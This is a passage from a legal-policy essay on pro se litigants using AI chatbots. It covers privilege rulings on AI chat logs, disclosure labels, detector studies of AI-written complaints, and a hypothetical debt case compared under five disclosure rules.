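In *Morgan v. V2X, Inc*, decided in March, Magistrate Judge Maritza Dominguez Braswell (2026) sided with Patti. She noted that Heppner's case was criminal, whereas the federal rule for civil cases protects material prepared by a party as well as by a lawyer. She also pointed out that a pro se litigant is both party and advocate, and that people who use e-mail don't give up all privacy just because a company stores their messages. For civil cases, her reading is more convincing than Rakoff's because it follows the text of the civil rule.

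A litigant still has to show that the protection applies. According to a tracker by the law firm Crowell (2026), a federal court in Florida refused in October to protect a defendant's AI chats as a group. The defendant had to show that each document had been prepared in anticipation of litigation. A tenant who asks a chatbot about late rent before any dispute begins might fail this test, although the same conversation with a lawyer could be privileged.

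The Colorado case also provides a reason other than blame for naming an AI tool. The plaintiff, Archie Morgan, appeared to have put his former employer's confidential information into an AI system. Dominguez Braswell did not make him hand over the chats, but she ordered him to name any system he had used for this so that the company could find out where its information had gone.

For the rest of the case, she barred both sides from uploading confidential information to an AI service unless a contract prohibited the provider from training on it, limited how it could be shared, and let the user delete it. Anyone relying on such a contract had to keep written proof of its terms. She acknowledged that this would rule out most free and cheap tools, putting people without lawyers at a disadvantage.

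These rulings would also weaken any rule that litigants must keep their chat logs. A log is much less useful for finding out how an error got into a document if the other side can't read it. A judge could read it privately instead. Patti did this with two internal investigation reports before deciding that Warner, who had requested them from the defendants, could not have them.

### If most documents have a label

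A label helps readers only if it distinguishes some documents from others. Like Grossman, Grimm and Brown, Perlman objected that disclosure orders could cover the use of ordinary software. He noted that Microsoft Word suggested ways to complete his sentences as he wrote. Most of the orders would also cover a lawyer who only asked a chatbot to suggest weaknesses in an argument, and Perlman saw no clear reason why a court needs to know that.

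Suppose that 1 percent of filings with AI-generated text contain a fake citation, compared with 0.1 percent of other filings, and that every filing with AI text is labelled. If a fifth of all filings contain AI text, a labelled filing is about 3.6 times as likely as the average filing to contain a fake citation. If nine in ten contain AI text, it is only 1.1 times as likely, and a judge who checked the labelled filings first would be checking nearly every filing.

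For *Pro Se Automation* (2026), Shah and Levy ran an AI-text detector from Pangram Labs on 1,600 federal complaints by people without lawyers, 200 from each year from 2019 to 2026. eDiscovery Today's *Spike in Pro Se Filings* (2026) reports that the detector flagged 0.1 percent of the complaints from 2019 to 2022, 3.5 percent of those from 2024, 10.5 percent from 2025 and 18 percent from early 2026.

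eDiscovery Today warns that detectors can be inaccurate, but this one flagged only about one of the 800 complaints from 2019 to 2022, almost all of which predate ChatGPT, so it rarely misclassified litigants' own writing as AI. The 2026 figure is less precise because it comes from a sample of 200, and the true share could easily be anywhere from 13 to 24 percent.

A label limited to AI-written text would therefore apply to roughly a fifth of pro se complaints, which could be useful if people complied. A label for any AI assistance would cover many more, since the detector cannot identify complaints for which AI was used only for research or brainstorming. Perlman's objection is already strong against broad rules, and it will apply to narrower ones too if AI-written complaints become the norm. The label "Prepared with the assistance of counsel" should remain informative for longer, because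 lawyers can draft only a limited number of documents.

### Polished papers and generous reading

*The New Pro Se* found that the share of federal civil cases brought by pro se plaintiffs rose from 11.33 percent before generative AI became widespread to 16.94 percent afterwards. MLex's *AI Drives Spike In Pro Se Filings But Not Courtroom Success* reports that the increase is clearest in relatively simple cases, such as consumer credit disputes, foreclosures and employment discrimination. One would expect this pattern if AI were responsible, since chatbots are good at producing standard documents.

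Georgetown Law's *A Response to Access to Justice in the Age of AI* notes that filings began to rise in 2021, before ChatGPT's release. But *The New Pro Se* reports that the increase remains after adjusting for earlier trends, so AI probably explains some of it.

Complaints containing AI text are too few to explain all of the 5.6-point increase. If pro se plaintiffs bring about 17 percent of civil cases, and 10.5 percent of their complaints contain AI text, as in Shah and Levy's 2025 sample, then such complaints open less than 2 percent of all civil cases. That is about a third of the increase. Some of the other new plaintiffs may have used AI to research a claim and then written the complaint themselves.

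Whatever the cause, courts have more to read. Shah and Levy found that pro se cases in 2025 generated 158 percent more docket entries per court in their first 180 days than the pre-AI average, and that the cases were not ending any faster. Bloomberg Law's *Wake Up Call* (2026) reports that judges and legal experts are also worried about the length and complexity of AI-generated filings.

Under *Haines*, judges are supposed to read filings by people without lawyers generously, but AI makes it harder to tell who needs that generosity. When a clumsy complaint omits an essential fact, a judge may assume that the writer didn't know it mattered and allow a correction. If AI has made the complaint read like a lawyer's work, the judge may assume instead that the fact does not exist, and the litigant then loses the benefit of the doubt without having had a lawyer's advice.

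An AI declaration could help such a litigant by explaining why the complaint is so polished. It could also counter an opponent's suspicion of ghostwriting, like the one faced in 1996 by the pro se defendant in Florida who had learned to write like his former lawyer. Nobody seems to have tested whether judges would accept this explanation, and the experiments on trust suggest that some might hold the declaration against the litigant.

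Warner's case shows how a judge who sees only a litigant's best arguments can overestimate her ability to run a case. Patti repeatedly quoted Warner's arguments against producing her AI records and agreed with them. But Warner had also filed "notices" that court practice did not allow, and she never took a deposition, even though questioning witnesses could have helped her identify missing records.

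Dominguez Braswell began her order with a short, plain-language summary telling Morgan what he had to do, which helped him regardless of who had drafted his papers.

### One debt case under five rules

Suppose a debt buyer sues Cole for $4,200 on an old credit card. Cole's answer says the claim is too old because he made his last payment in March 2019. In fact he made another payment in 2021, which might mean the debt buyer sued in time. Cole signed the answer, but either a volunteer lawyer or a free chatbot drafted it. The wording is the same in both cases.

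The table compares five possible rules, assuming that the lawyer did not use AI and that the record-keeping rule requires Cole to save his drafts and messages.

| Rule | Drafter | What the court learns | Whom it can penalise | Who has reason to hide something |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Named signature | Lawyer | Who the lawyer is, and that the lawyer vouches for the answer | Cole and the lawyer | The lawyer, who may fear having to take on the whole case |
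| Named signature | Chatbot | Nothing, because no lawyer was involved | Cole | Nobody |
| Anonymous label | Lawyer | That a lawyer helped, but not which one | Cole, and the lawyer if the court gets the name | Cole, if he wants a generous reading |
| Anonymous label | Chatbot | Nothing, if the label covers only lawyers | Cole | Nobody |
| AI declaration | Lawyer | Nothing about the lawyer | Cole, and the lawyer if someone finds out | Nobody |
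| AI declaration | Chatbot | That AI drafted the answer | Cole | Cole, who may fear extra suspicion |
| Verification | Lawyer | That Cole says he checked the answer | Cole, and the lawyer if someone finds out | Cole, if he did not check |
| Verification | Chatbot | That Cole says he checked the answer | Cole | Cole, if he did not check |
| Record-keeping | Lawyer | Nothing at first, and perhaps little later because of privilege | Cole, and the lawyer if the records reveal the name | Whoever supplied the wrong date |
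| Record-keeping | Chatbot | Nothing at first, but perhaps later where the date came from | Cole | Cole, if he supplied the wrong date |

The label and the AI declaration would not show the court that the date is wrong. Only the verification rule directly requires Cole to check his bank records before filing. If he doesn't, the debt buyer may find the error in its own records. A saved chat could then show whether Cole typed the wrong date or the chatbot added it, if the judge is willing to read it. Cole is responsible for the date either way, but a judge should punish a lie more severely than an oversight.

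Only the named-signature rule guarantees the court a second person to hold responsible, and only if a lawyer helped. A lawyer who has to sign has a good reason to ask for the bank records, so the answer might be more accurate. But some volunteers would probably stop drafting answers if they had to sign them. Cole might then use the chatbot, and the court would have a draft that no lawyer had seen and nobody but Cole to penalise. Before chatbots, a litigant who lost a volunteer's help would usually have written the answer alone, and the judge would probably have been able to tell.
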